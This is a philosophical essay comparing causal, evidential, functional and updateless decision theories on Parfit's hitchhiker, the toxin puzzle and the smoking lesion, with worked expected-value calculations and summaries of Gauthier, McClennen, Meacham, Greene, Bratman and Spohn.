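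The cliff case counts against changing whatever would explain the act, so it is a problem for any view that lets Joe set everything inside him, including his fears. It is less of a problem for an agent that sets only its algorithm's output. Such an agent can suppose that it decides to go to the edge while its fear stays the same, and it gets the sensible answer. The case therefore doesn't decide between setting the act and setting the output.

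The other objection is that choosing a change already assumes a norm. A causal decision theorist holds the contents of the box fixed because she thinks an act should be judged by its effects. A one-boxer changes them because he thinks what matters is how well people who decide his way do. If so, we can't determine which of them is right by translating "should" into "would", because the translation already depends on the norm. Salamon's account can accommodate this objection, since she presents the translation as a way of locating the disagreement. But the objection still means that nobody can derive the reduction of ought from facts about Joe's brain and the graph alone.

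Someone building Joe to win as much money as possible also needs a way of supposing things, because she has to compare what would happen if she built him in different ways. Asking how she would build him may therefore not be a more neutral approach. If she accepts CDT and finishes Joe before the being arrives with its scanner, she will make him a one-boxer, because her design will affect what the scan finds. If she can rewire him after the being has left, she will make him a two-boxer, because the box is already full or empty. Her theory and aim are the same both times, and she would still need a reason for Joe to follow the earlier design once the being is gone.

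## Parfit's hitchhiker: does a good disposition make the act rational?

In Parfit's hitchhiker, many people think an agent should stick to an earlier design even after it has served its purpose. The case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) add figures to it in *Functional Decision Theory*. A man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She offers to take him to the city if he agrees to give her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She will have no way to make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Let's also assume that he cares only about his life and his money, so gratitude and the wrongness of breaking a promise give him no reason to pay.

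### What it is worth to be a payer

Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time, both about people who would pay and about people who wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares give a figure only for detecting lies, so the 1% chance that she doubts an honest man is an assumption. A payer loses $1,000 if she rescues him and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. A non-payer loses nothing if she rescues him.

Payer: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

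Non-payer: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Being a payer is worth $979,010 more than being a non-payer. Most of a payer's expected loss comes from the chance that the driver wrongly leaves him behind. With a $1,000 fare, being a payer is still better if the driver is right only slightly more than 50.025% of the time. If she is right 99% of the time, it is better until the fare reaches about $989,900.

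Once he is in the city, though, he would be $1,000 better off not paying. Under CDT, he should keep the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. He should also keep it under EDT, because he already knows he is safe and paying would give him no further evidence of that. If he follows either theory and foresees this, he can't honestly say in the desert that he will pay, and the driver will probably leave him there.

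EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but not paying here, because the hitchhiker already knows he has been rescued. Suppose instead that he passes out, wakes up blindfolded, and has to decide whether to authorize the payment before learning where he is. The payment goes through only if he is in the city. Authorizing it is now evidence that the driver rescued him, so the expected value is −$10,990 if he authorizes it and −$990,000 if he doesn't, and EDT recommends authorizing it. If he takes the blindfold off first and sees the city, EDT recommends keeping the money.

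If the driver uses a lie detector, a man who sincerely expects to pay but changes his mind at the cash machine isn't lying in the desert. The driver rescues him 99% of the time and he never pays, so his expected loss is $10,000, which is $990 less than a payer's. He therefore does best by wrongly believing that he will pay. We can remove this advantage by having the driver predict whether he will pay instead, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares describe her when they compare the case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

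The transparent Newcomb problem, in which Fred saw his million and left the other $1,000 behind, has the same structure as the hitchhiker case. In both, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that he will give up $1,000 after getting it. But some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that their answers differ because the money is more vivid in the Newcomb story and death is more vivid in the hitchhiker story, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. They conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that are so easily swayed. This weakens the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay as well as the intuition against one-boxing.

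Under FDT, the hitchhiker should pay. A follower of CDT or EDT takes it as given that he is in the city and compares his acts. A follower of FDT uses the same information to identify which output he is choosing, which is what his decision procedure produces when it learns that he has reached the city. If it produces "pay", the driver probably foresaw this and rescued him, and if it produces "keep the money", she probably left him to die. So at the cash machine he still compares −$10,990 for paying with −$990,000 for keeping the money. He supposes that if he were to keep the money, he would probably not be standing there. A causal decision theorist will object that he is already there, and that nothing he does now will put him back in the desert.

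### Gauthier's argument

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would pay better. His "constrained maximizer" considers which acts would be best now, but also which acts it would have been best to plan on earlier. Applied to the hitchhiker, the argument goes like this:

1. A disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to give him at least as much utility as he would get with any alternative disposition.
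2. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to perform the acts that express it.
3. The hitchhiker can expect at least as much utility from being disposed to pay as from any alternative.
4. Therefore, it is rational for him to pay once he is in the city.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first and third premises if we assess dispositions before the driver makes her prediction. The theorist rejects the second premise, which reduces oughts to dispositions.

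Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar premise, that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Binding yourself takes foresight and sometimes money, and an agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same benefit without needing either. They add that a correct decision theory should imply that agents ought to use it. CDT implies that an agent should stop using CDT in future problems of this kind, while still using it in any already under way. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this and say it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

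I don't think the argument from binding shows that paying is rational. Signing a contract in the desert that let the driver take $1,000 straight from the hitchhiker's account would be rational because, like taking the one-boxing pill, it would cause the benefit. But paying at the cash machine without a contract no longer causes anything he wants, so his reason to sign doesn't by itself give him a reason to pay.

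### The man who ignores threats

Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and he called this "rational irrationality". On this view, the hitchhiker should make himself disposed to pay if he can, though paying will still be irrational when the time comes. MacAskill similarly holds that an agent should become disposed to one-box if they can, though one-boxing itself is still irrational. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, however, he rejects the phrase "rational irrationality".

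Parfit also had a counterexample to Gauthier's second premise, and Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a variation of it. Tom has an obvious disposition to carry out his threats, no matter how much this harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe can see that Tom means it and shines them. Later, Joe takes a pill that gives him an equally obvious disposition to ignore threats, no matter how much this harms him. When Tom sees what the pill has done, he leaves Joe alone. But one day a mental glitch causes Tom to threaten Joe anyway. Joe ignores him, and the bomb kills them both.

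If glitches are rare enough, taking the pill could be worth the small risk of dying, because it would spare Joe a lifetime of threats. His disposition would then be rational by Gauthier's first premise, and the second premise would imply that it was rational for him to ignore the last threat. Chappell thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong, because Joe could have saved his life by shining some shoes.

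One reply is that Joe took the wrong pill. A better one would have disposed him to ignore all threats except those that obviously come from a glitch, since giving in to those wouldn't encourage Tom to make more. This works if Joe can tell when Tom has had a glitch and Tom can't fake one. Otherwise the exception is useless or invites more threats, and the cruder disposition may be the best one available.

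Another reply is that the pill left Joe with no decision to make. If he couldn't have shined the shoes, it makes little sense to say that he should have. But then the defender of Gauthier can't call ignoring the threat rational either, nor can he call paying rational for a hitchhiker who can't help doing it. The second premise is only interesting if the agent can act against his disposition.

A commenter under the post uses game theory to argue that Joe doesn't really want to be irrational, but wants Tom to believe that he will ignore threats. On this account, Joe has to be that way only because Tom can see what he is like. If Tom believes it and stays away, Joe loses nothing by having the disposition. This explains why the disposition is valuable, but not what Joe should do if Tom turns up anyway. It also helps less with the hitchhiker, whose disposition costs him $1,000 whenever it gets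 him rescued.

Another commenter objects that Chappell also relies on a demon who tortures people for being rational, and says that no decision theory should have to cope with punishment for how someone thinks. That objection to the demon is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the bomb story. Tom responds only to what Joe would do, so the story meets the standard of fairness that defenders of FDT require.

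### Plans, resolutions and strategies

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates Gauthier's proposal in terms of plans. If following a plan that includes a later act maximizes expected utility at some time, the agent should perform that act when the time comes. Greene points out that the proposal doesn't specify when to assess the plan. In the desert, the best plan includes paying, and in the city, the best plan is to keep the money. The proposal differs from ordinary maximizing only if the earlier assessment overrides the later one, and Gauthier's opponents deny that it does.

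Gauthier retreated from this position in 1993, holding instead that it is rational to follow a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. On this view, the hitchhiker can rationally pay, because he is $1,000 poorer but would otherwise probably be dead. Joe can't rationally ignore the last threat, because he would have survived if he had never committed to ignoring threats. The revised view therefore avoids the counterexample, but, as Greene notes, it works for assurances and fails for threats. Suppose someone threatens to do something that would hurt himself as well as his victim. If the victim doesn't give in, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than if he had never made it, so on the revised view he shouldn't carry it out. Anyone who knows that he holds this view can safely ignore his threat.

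Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) relies on actual resolutions. A resolute chooser works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve even if another act would then be better. The hitchhiker resolves in the desert to pay, so he pays. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some are based on the claim that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. In others, the first step is to assess ways of deliberating, and the second is to infer that it is rational to act on a beneficial one. Arguments of this second kind need a premise like Gauthier's, but about ways of deliberating instead of dispositions.

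A resolution can guide the agent only if he makes it in time. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, he first hears about the prediction when someone offers him the boxes, so Greene concludes that under resolute choice he should two-box. The same problem arises in the hitchhiker case if the driver finds the hitchhiker unconscious, predicts what he would do on waking up in the city, and rescues him only if she expects him to pay. He has made no promise or resolution, so resolute choice gives him no reason to pay. But being a payer is still just as valuable to him.

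Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) replaces the resolution the agent made with one he would have made. It ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an available act to every decision problem, by their expected utility under the agent's initial credences, meaning the probabilities he would start from without any evidence. For a strategy CS:

Cohesive expected utility of CS = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

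Here w ranges over possible worlds, u(w) is the utility of w, and ic(w : CS) is the initial credence in w on the supposition that the agent follows the strategy. The colon can stand for either causal or evidential supposition. The agent then does whatever the best strategy assigns to his present problem, so the man who was unconscious pays because he would have bound himself to pay.

Greene prefers the causal reading but finds a problem with it. A strategy of one-boxing causes a million to be in the box only if the agent is living before the prediction, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know whether he is. With an almost perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy as long as the probability that he is living before the prediction is above about 0.001. But it is hard to say what probability someone without any evidence should give to it being before noon on a certain day. If that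 probability is small enough, the theory recommends two-boxing. The same problem affects the hitchhiker, since binding himself to pay helps only if he does it before the driver decides. The table below assumes that the agent is likely enough to be living before the prediction or the driver's decision.

| View | What settles the act | Hitchhiker who agreed to pay | Hitchhiker who was unconscious |
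|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | The value of each act, given that he is in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money |
| Gauthier, 1986 | The best plan at an earlier time | Pay | Pay, if the time is before the prediction |
| Gauthier, 1993 | Whether following a commitment leaves him better off than never making it | Pay | No reason to pay |
| McClennen | The resolution he made | Pay | No reason to pay |
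| Meacham | The strategy he would have chosen | Pay | Pay |
| FDT | The best output of his decision procedure | Pay | Pay |

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene calls theories like these "success-first", because they aim to connect rationality more closely with doing well. He thinks choosing a decision theory is like testing a medicine. A researcher varies the independent variable, holds fixed everything it doesn't affect, and measures the results. Decision theorists do this in thought experiments, where the description of the case determines the results.

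The hitchhiker case allows two such experiments. We could take people who have just reached the city and make half of them pay, and that half would end up $1,000 poorer than the rest. Or we could assign people a decision theory before they go into the desert. Those given a theory that requires paying would lose $10,990 on average, and those given a theory that forbids it would lose $990,000. Both experiments are sound. According to Greene, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem really disagree about which kind of experiment to run, and one-boxers can prefer the second without giving up causal reasoning.

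His main reason for testing theories is that false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can stop people getting what they want, but it would be odd if rationality could too. If two people have the same aims, accurate beliefs, unlimited ability to calculate and equal luck, the one who tends to do better is plausibly the more rational. Like Yudkowsky, he rejects the excuse that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. If two-boxers think acts are what matters, he says, they should accept that rational people end up worse off.

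Many two-boxers accept this, as Lewis did in his answer to "why ain'cha rich?". The comparison with medicine doesn't show that they are wrong, because we can test a medicine's effects without deciding what makes it right for a particular patient to take it today. To get from the best theory to the rational act, Greene needs the principle that the rational act is the one recommended by the theory that performs best in the case at hand. This principle is Gauthier's second premise with theories in place of dispositions.

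Greene also limits what counts as a test of a theory. If someone made the prediction before the agent was born, the theory the agent adopts can't have caused the prediction. The case then tests whatever produced the agent, which in Greene's view isn't evidence of how rationally the agent decides. So he doesn't advise people to act as the best possible design for them would. He finds none of the success-first theories he examines entirely satisfactory.

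### What the two-boxer envies

Yudkowsky has another argument for judging choices by how well the people who make them fare. He says a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice. It makes sense to envy good genes, but Rachel, who two-boxed and got $1,000, envies Irene only for having one-boxed. Rachel has no excuse, because she could have done the same.

Chappell replies that Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice. She wishes she had had that disposition, so that the predictor filled the box, and had then surprised everyone by taking both boxes. She should envy the disposition because, as with Joe and the brain scanner, changing it before the prediction would probably have brought her a million, while changing only her act would have left her with nothing.

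A one-boxer might answer that Rachel is wishing for something almost impossible. Something in her would have to make her take both boxes, and a good enough predictor would have found it. With a perfect predictor, nobody can have the one-boxer's disposition and also get the extra money from taking both boxes. But this shows only that Rachel can't have everything she would like, not that one-boxing would have improved her own situation.

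The two kinds of envy are easier to separate in the hitchhiker case. Suppose there are 100 payers and 100 non-payers, and the driver predicts 99 of each group correctly. One payer and 99 non-payers are left to die in the desert. Those non-payers can envy the payers for being the sort of people the driver rescues, but they can't wish they had paid at the cash machine, because they never reached it. The one non-payer who reaches the city has no reason to envy anyone, because he rode for free and the 99 rescued payers each paid $1,000.

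Others in the discussion objected to the problem itself. One said that lying to a stranger to save your life should be easy, and that theorists should study repeated encounters, where honesty earns a reputation, instead of revising decision theory to suit a single strange one. Another asked readers to imagine being asked online whether they would pay a driver $100. If they said no, a future driver might look them up and leave them to die. If they said yes but meant no, they would be lying to everyone in the discussion. If they said yes and meant it, they would have given up CDT and EDT. This example is realistic, but it brings reputation back in. CDT can already recommend paying if the next driver will hear about it, so the theories disagree only when no future driver will find out.

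### Which agents get the most utility

Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow FDT get more utility in the hitchhiker problem than those who follow CDT or EDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that claims like this shift in meaning. Sometimes they are about how much utility people who follow a theory get over their lives, and sometimes about the average result if someone faced the same problem many times. At other times they are about expected utility, with no indication of the point at which to calculate it.

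These differences change the answer in the case of the 200 hitchhikers. Payers do far better if we count everyone who was stranded, but non-payers do better by $1,000 each if we count only those who reached the city. MacAskill makes a similar point about the claim that we would want a beloved daughter to follow FDT. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in her opaque box, but CDT if he knew and she didn't. Likewise, a mother who hears that her son has safely reached the city should hope, for the sake of his finances, that he isn't a payer.

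UDT avoids this ambiguity because it always calculates expected utility from the agent's earlier probabilities, or prior. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, defends this standard in his comments on the critique. He thinks a decision problem should always come with a way of predictably putting agents into it. On his view, the hitchhiker's problem should therefore include the desert and the driver's prediction, and we should count all 200 people.

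MacAskill objects that the prior can be out of date. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. You should obviously choose hummus, although the prior favoured avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you learn. Judged by the prior, the best policy is to taste both and take whichever you prefer, so UDT also recommends hummus.

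This answers the sandwich example, but only because your choice of sandwich doesn't affect what you find out about your tastes. The hitchhiker's policy does affect what he finds out, since people who would keep the money rarely learn that they have reached the city. In cases like his, following the policy that is best according to your prior differs from doing what is best given what you know. Following that policy costs him only $1,000 at the cash machine, but in the Bomb case it means certain death.

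### Whether decision theory is about dispositions at all

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT's supporters have changed the subject. A decision theory, in his view, is an account of which decisions are rational. He considers which dispositions are good to have and how to program an AI to be interesting but separate questions. Suppose a predictor blackmails only people he expects to hand over $100. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that it is good to be someone who would refuse, but he thinks that if you are being blackmailed anyway, and $100 would stop the predictor from ruining your life, it is rational to pay.

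The distinction between rational acts and rational dispositions is real, but it doesn't defeat FDT. If "rational" just means having the best effects from now on, then keeping the money is rational by definition, and FDT supporters can agree but say they were asking a different question. If it means what the hitchhiker has most reason to do, then the distinction doesn't tell us whether a good disposition gives him a reason to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar problem because they reserve "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory endorses, so their critics can reply that they were asking about the act.

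A better argument against FDT uses a case where following a good disposition seems foolish even though nobody has made a promise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives one. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended not having children, the man might never have been born. FDT therefore seems to tell him to have children, although he already exists and they would only make his life worse. His birth, like the hitchhiker's rescue, depended on what a decision procedure would recommend. Someone who thinks that only the hitchhiker should follow the procedure may be more moved by the hitchhiker's promise than by the value of his disposition.

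*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, another post from July 2026, offered a compromise. It agrees that paying the driver is irrational, but suggests that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It calls this "the great commitment". Someone who has made it wishes at the cash machine that he could keep his $1,000, but pays out of loyalty to his past self. The post compares this with telling yourself at night to get up early and then doing it although you no longer want to. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how to make our future selves irrational in useful ways. The author doesn't favour this framing, but thinks it gives the same practical advice as FDT while requiring philosophers to accept much less.

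A general commitment solves part of McClennen's problem, because it covers predictions that nobody warned the agent about. A man who made it last year should pay even if he was unconscious when the driver found him. The post calls the commitment tautologically good, but that is true only for predictions made after the commitment. The post concedes that earlier predictions could be an exception, but says hardly anyone has been predicting us closely enough for this to matter. The commitment still differs from FDT in these cases. Suppose the driver has already rescued an unconscious man, who first hears of the commitment on his way to the cash machine. Under FDT, he should pay. If he makes the commitment now and applies it to this driver, he will lose $1,000, and the commitment can't have helped to get him out of the desert.

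## The toxin puzzle: being paid for an intention

In the toxin puzzle, the reward depends only on what someone intends, whereas the driver in the hitchhiker case cares about what the man will do when he reaches the city. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check her intention, and she has no doubt that it works. She would receive the money hours before it is time to drink, and she may change her mind once she has it.

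| | She drinks | She doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 |
| She doesn't intend to drink | A day's illness | Nothing |

She would happily be ill for a day to get a million dollars, and it looks as though she needn't even be ill. But if she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin, and Kavka says that at most she intends to intend to drink it.

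Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her, or signing a contract to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party, if she doesn't drink. Either would give her a good reason to drink, so she could easily intend to. But the billionaire's contract rules out such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist or making herself forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

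Ranking the four outcomes doesn't tell her how to reach the best one. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the optimal action, but concluded that the action it suggested was irrational and the model useless to a rational player.

### Why she can't just intend

Kavka's scanner reads an intention, which an agent normally forms by deciding on a particular act, whereas the scanner in Newcomb's problem could read a standing disposition that she has never thought about. The intention comes between the dispositions that shape her deliberation and the act. She may intend at midnight to drink the toxin and then change her mind at breakfast, so the scanner can be perfectly accurate even if she never drinks it.

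Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons to act, where a reason is something the agent values about the act or its possible consequences. The million is a consequence of intending to drink, not of drinking. She therefore has an excellent reason to intend but no reason to drink, and without a reason to drink she can't form the intention. If intentions were commands that people gave themselves, she could give the command at midnight. Beliefs work similarly. An offer of a million dollars to believe that Paris is in Spain would give her a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional".

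Some theories of intention seem to explain how intending to drink the toxin could give the drinker a reason to drink it, but she needs a reason before she forms the intention. According to Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Robert Audi's account implies that once you intend to mow a lawn, you want to mow it more than you want to do anything else. If desires provide reasons, you then have a good reason to mow it. Mintoff doubts that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs in this way.

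Once she has checked her bank balance, CDT and EDT both recommend not drinking the toxin, for the same reasons they recommend that the rescued hitchhiker keep his money. FDT can recommend drinking if she forms intentions by working out what she will later decide. In that case, she runs the same computation at midnight and in the afternoon, and if its output is "drink", she intends to drink and gets paid. UDT also recommends drinking in that case, because the policy of drinking has the higher expected value before midnight.

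### Whether the best disposition is an option

Discussions of the best disposition often assume that the agent could have it if she wanted it, perhaps by taking a pill, but Kavka's contract forbids such a pill. If he is right about intentions, she can't simply choose to be in the best state at midnight, which is intending to drink the toxin, even though she can choose to drink it.

The puzzle counts against the idea that an agent can stand outside her dispositions and pick among them, but it doesn't refute the reduction of choice. If choosing is an algorithm giving its output, then the output should depend on the algorithm's inputs, which here include everything the agent knows about the toxin and bank transfers, so she can want a different output without producing it.

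The toxin puzzle creates a bigger problem for the reduction of ought, because whether the agent can have the best disposition depends partly on whether she already thinks she ought to drink the toxin. If she rejects the reduction, she sees no reason to drink and can't form the intention, but if she accepts it, she may be able to. Believing the reduction could therefore earn her a million dollars, but that isn't evidence that the reduction is true.

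### Gauthier's case for drinking

Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle agree that an ordinary agent can't win the money. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier argues that a rational agent can form the intention because it will be rational for her to drink when the time comes.

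He applies his revised test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. If she drinks, she has a million dollars and a day of illness, which is better than having neither, as she would if she had never committed herself. So on this test she should drink, even though she would now be better off pouring the toxin away.

Under this test, people may break some foolish commitments. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. She may break the promise, because keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. But if she offers $100 for something worth $100 to her, the offer binds her even if the owner would have sold it for $50. A lower offer would have been better for her, but making no offer would not. By the same test, an agent who checks her account and finds that the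 scanner missed her intention shouldn't drink the toxin, since she would be ill without having been paid.

Gauthier also imagines a donor who would accept a physical guarantee that the agent will take the toxin. Before midnight, she lies down on a couch that will hold her in place until morning, with a tube set to release the toxin into her mouth at eight. A million dollars would be worth an uncomfortable night and a day's illness. Gauthier argues that if using the couch is rational, it must also be rational simply to make up her mind to drink and get a night's sleep. His opponent can agree that making up her mind would be the better method if it worked. But the couch works by taking away her choice in the morning, so it doesn't show what she should do if she still has one.

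MacIntosh (2022) lists among Gauthier's principles that it is rational to intend an action only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. Kavka's explanation relies on a similar principle. Kavka starts from the claim that drinking the toxin is irrational and infers that a rational agent can't intend to drink it, whereas Gauthier starts from the benefits of intending to drink it and infers that drinking it is rational. Such a principle alone doesn't settle which inference is correct. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes both Gauthier's and McClennen's attempts to connect rationally forming an intention with rationally carrying it out.

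A third possibility is to drop the link and say that she should intend to drink but shouldn't drink. Gauthier objects that she would then have to get around her own rationality, for instance by convincing herself of something false about her reasons. He prefers an account of rationality on which she doesn't need to. That is attractive, but a critic can reply that the puzzle may simply be a case in which someone with accurate beliefs about her reasons misses out on the money.

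### When to reopen a plan

An agent could also drink the toxin because she made a plan last night and doesn't reconsider it. Michael Bratman has worked out in detail when it is reasonable not to reconsider a plan. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) points out that people have limited time and attention, so they can't keep deliberating from scratch. They also need to predict their own behaviour to coordinate with others and with their later selves, for example when they book a hotel for a holiday.

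People usually stick to their plans without thinking about whether to do so. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman says that such cases depend on habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, which we can judge by their consequences. He limits this approach to unreflective cases to avoid "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's term for following a generally useful rule when breaking it would clearly be better. The limit matters in the toxin puzzle because the agent has all morning to think and knows that drinking will make her ill and gain her nothing. It is hard to see her as someone who sensibly didn't reconsider.

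Bratman's later view also covers people who do stop to think. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects both "resolution", which leaves agents too little room to change their plans, and "sophistication", which can't explain why they should sometimes keep to a plan when they now prefer something else. Suppose a pianist decides to have one glass of wine before a concert. At dinner she would rather have a second, but she knows she would regret it after the concert. Bratman's "no-regret" condition uses this expected regret to explain why she should stick to her plan.

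The condition gives the toxin drinker no similar reason. If she pours the toxin away, she will have a million dollars, feel fine, and not regret it. She can foresee this at midnight, so Kavka's difficulty returns. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and bases commitment on a person's trust in her own earlier intentions. On any such view, the drinker would still need a reason to trust an intention she formed only to pass the scan.

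### Spohn's reflexive models

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defends drinking the toxin without giving up CDT. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 but came to dislike the standard answer to "why ain'cha rich?", that predictors sometimes reward irrationality. He thought it must be "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists reach the wrong verdicts because their models leave out the agent's decision. His version of the toxin puzzle pays $10,000. The argument has four steps.

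1. An ordinary causal model of the puzzle contains the act of drinking, how the agent feels afterwards, the scanner's reading and the reward. Drinking affects only how she feels, and the reading affects only the reward. CDT therefore tells her not to drink. The intention, which the whole story is about, doesn't appear in the model.

2. A "reflexive" model adds the agent's decision state, meaning the beliefs and desires from which she decides, together with the resulting decision. This state causes her act. If she decides only when the glass is in front of her, the state comes after the scan and can't affect it, so she still shouldn't drink. But the scientist in Spohn's story asked her to decide before midnight. If she does, her decision state causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking.

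3. To evaluate her acts, Spohn removes the decision state from the model again. When we leave out a common cause, its effects are still correlated, and the smaller model needs an arrow between them to record this. Spohn draws the arrow from the act to the reading, although the reading comes first. He calls it a "shadow arrow". It doesn't mean that drinking changes the past, only that one decision produces both.

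4. The agent then maximizes expected value in the smaller model. Suppose the scanner is right 99% of the time and the illness is as bad as losing $500. Then the values are:

Drinking: 0.99 × $10,000 − $500 = $9,400

Not drinking: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100

She should therefore decide to drink. In Newcomb's problem, the decision state likewise causes both the agent's act and the prediction, so each option has the same value as under EDT, and she should one-box.

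Spohn denies that he has become an evidential decision theorist. Every arrow in his reflexive model represents ordinary causation, and he counts an act as evidence for something only when the decision itself is the common cause of both. Ellery Eells had already added a decision state to Newcomb's problem in 1982, but in his model an earlier, unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. Once the agent knows her own decision state, her act gives her no further information about the prediction, so she should two-box. Spohn holds that she should one-box because the prediction depends on the decision itself.

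### Evaluating the decision or the act

The main objection to Spohn's argument is that it evaluates the decision state instead of the act still open to the agent. A causal decision theorist can agree that deciding before midnight to drink would cause the payment, just as changing Joe's "innards" before the scan would have filled his box in the brain-scanner case. But Spohn uses his shadow arrow to count the payment in favor of drinking, although the decision caused it and drinking the next afternoon causes only illness.

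Another of Spohn's examples shows this more clearly. Suppose the desire to smoke causes lung cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn says that a rational person who knew this wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. That may be good advice for someone who can avoid the desire, but someone who already has it won't lower her risk by refusing a cigarette.

The objection also applies to the mathematics. Spohn assumes that an agent knows her own decision state. Given that knowledge, drinking tells her nothing more about the scanner's reading:

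P(reading | decision state, act) = P(reading | decision state)

The act and the reading are correlated in the smaller model only because Spohn removes this knowledge when he removes the decision state. He does so because the agent can't use the result of her deliberation as a premise while she is still deliberating. This reason is persuasive at midnight, but by the next afternoon she has finished deliberating and knows what she decided.

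Spohn's account of being decided suggests an answer. A woman may honestly promise to marry someone and, two weeks later, just as firmly decide against it. An observer can say that she decided twice, but Spohn thinks that if she had expected to decide again, she wouldn't really have decided the first time. Being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the toxin drinker walks into the room and empties the glass without further thought, making no later decision that his critics could evaluate.

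This describes someone who would win the money, but it doesn't show that drinking is rational if she stops to think. Once she reopens the question, Spohn's model of a late decision applies, and he agrees that under it she should not drink. It also doesn't answer Kavka's doubt about whether she can become so decided. In Spohn's smaller model, the reward is a reason to drink, whereas Kavka treats it only as a reason to intend to drink. An agent convinced by Spohn might therefore be able to form the intention, while one convinced by Kavka could not.

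Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, because the agent usually hears about the boxes after the prediction and seems to decide only then. He suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, by being rational, and that deliberating lets her discover this. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks commitments can be like that. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. An agent could have had such a commitment without noticing it, but a lifelong causal decision theorist who examined herself would find a commitment to two-boxing. To say that only the one-boxer's commitment comes from being rational, Spohn has to assume that rationality requires one-boxing.

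## The smoking lesion: when a disposition is only a cause of the act

In Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker case and the toxin puzzle, someone examines the agent and rewards her for what she is like. Nobody does this in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer much more often than non-smokers. The question is whether an agent should smoke if she would enjoy it and can't tell whether she has the lesion.

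*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that tobacco companies in the 1950s similarly blamed cancer on a gene that also causes the desire to smoke, because they assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the version with a lesion to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980).

### Good news and good results

Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 have the lesion, and that 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does.

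| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 160 | 40 |
| No lesion | 160 | 640 |

Half of the 320 smokers have the lesion, compared with 40 of the 680 non-smokers, or about 5.9%. Let smoking be worth $1,000 to the agent and let cancer cost her $1,000,000. EDT gives:

Smoking: $1,000 − 0.5 × $1,000,000 = −$499,000

Refraining: −0.0588 × $1,000,000 = −$58,800

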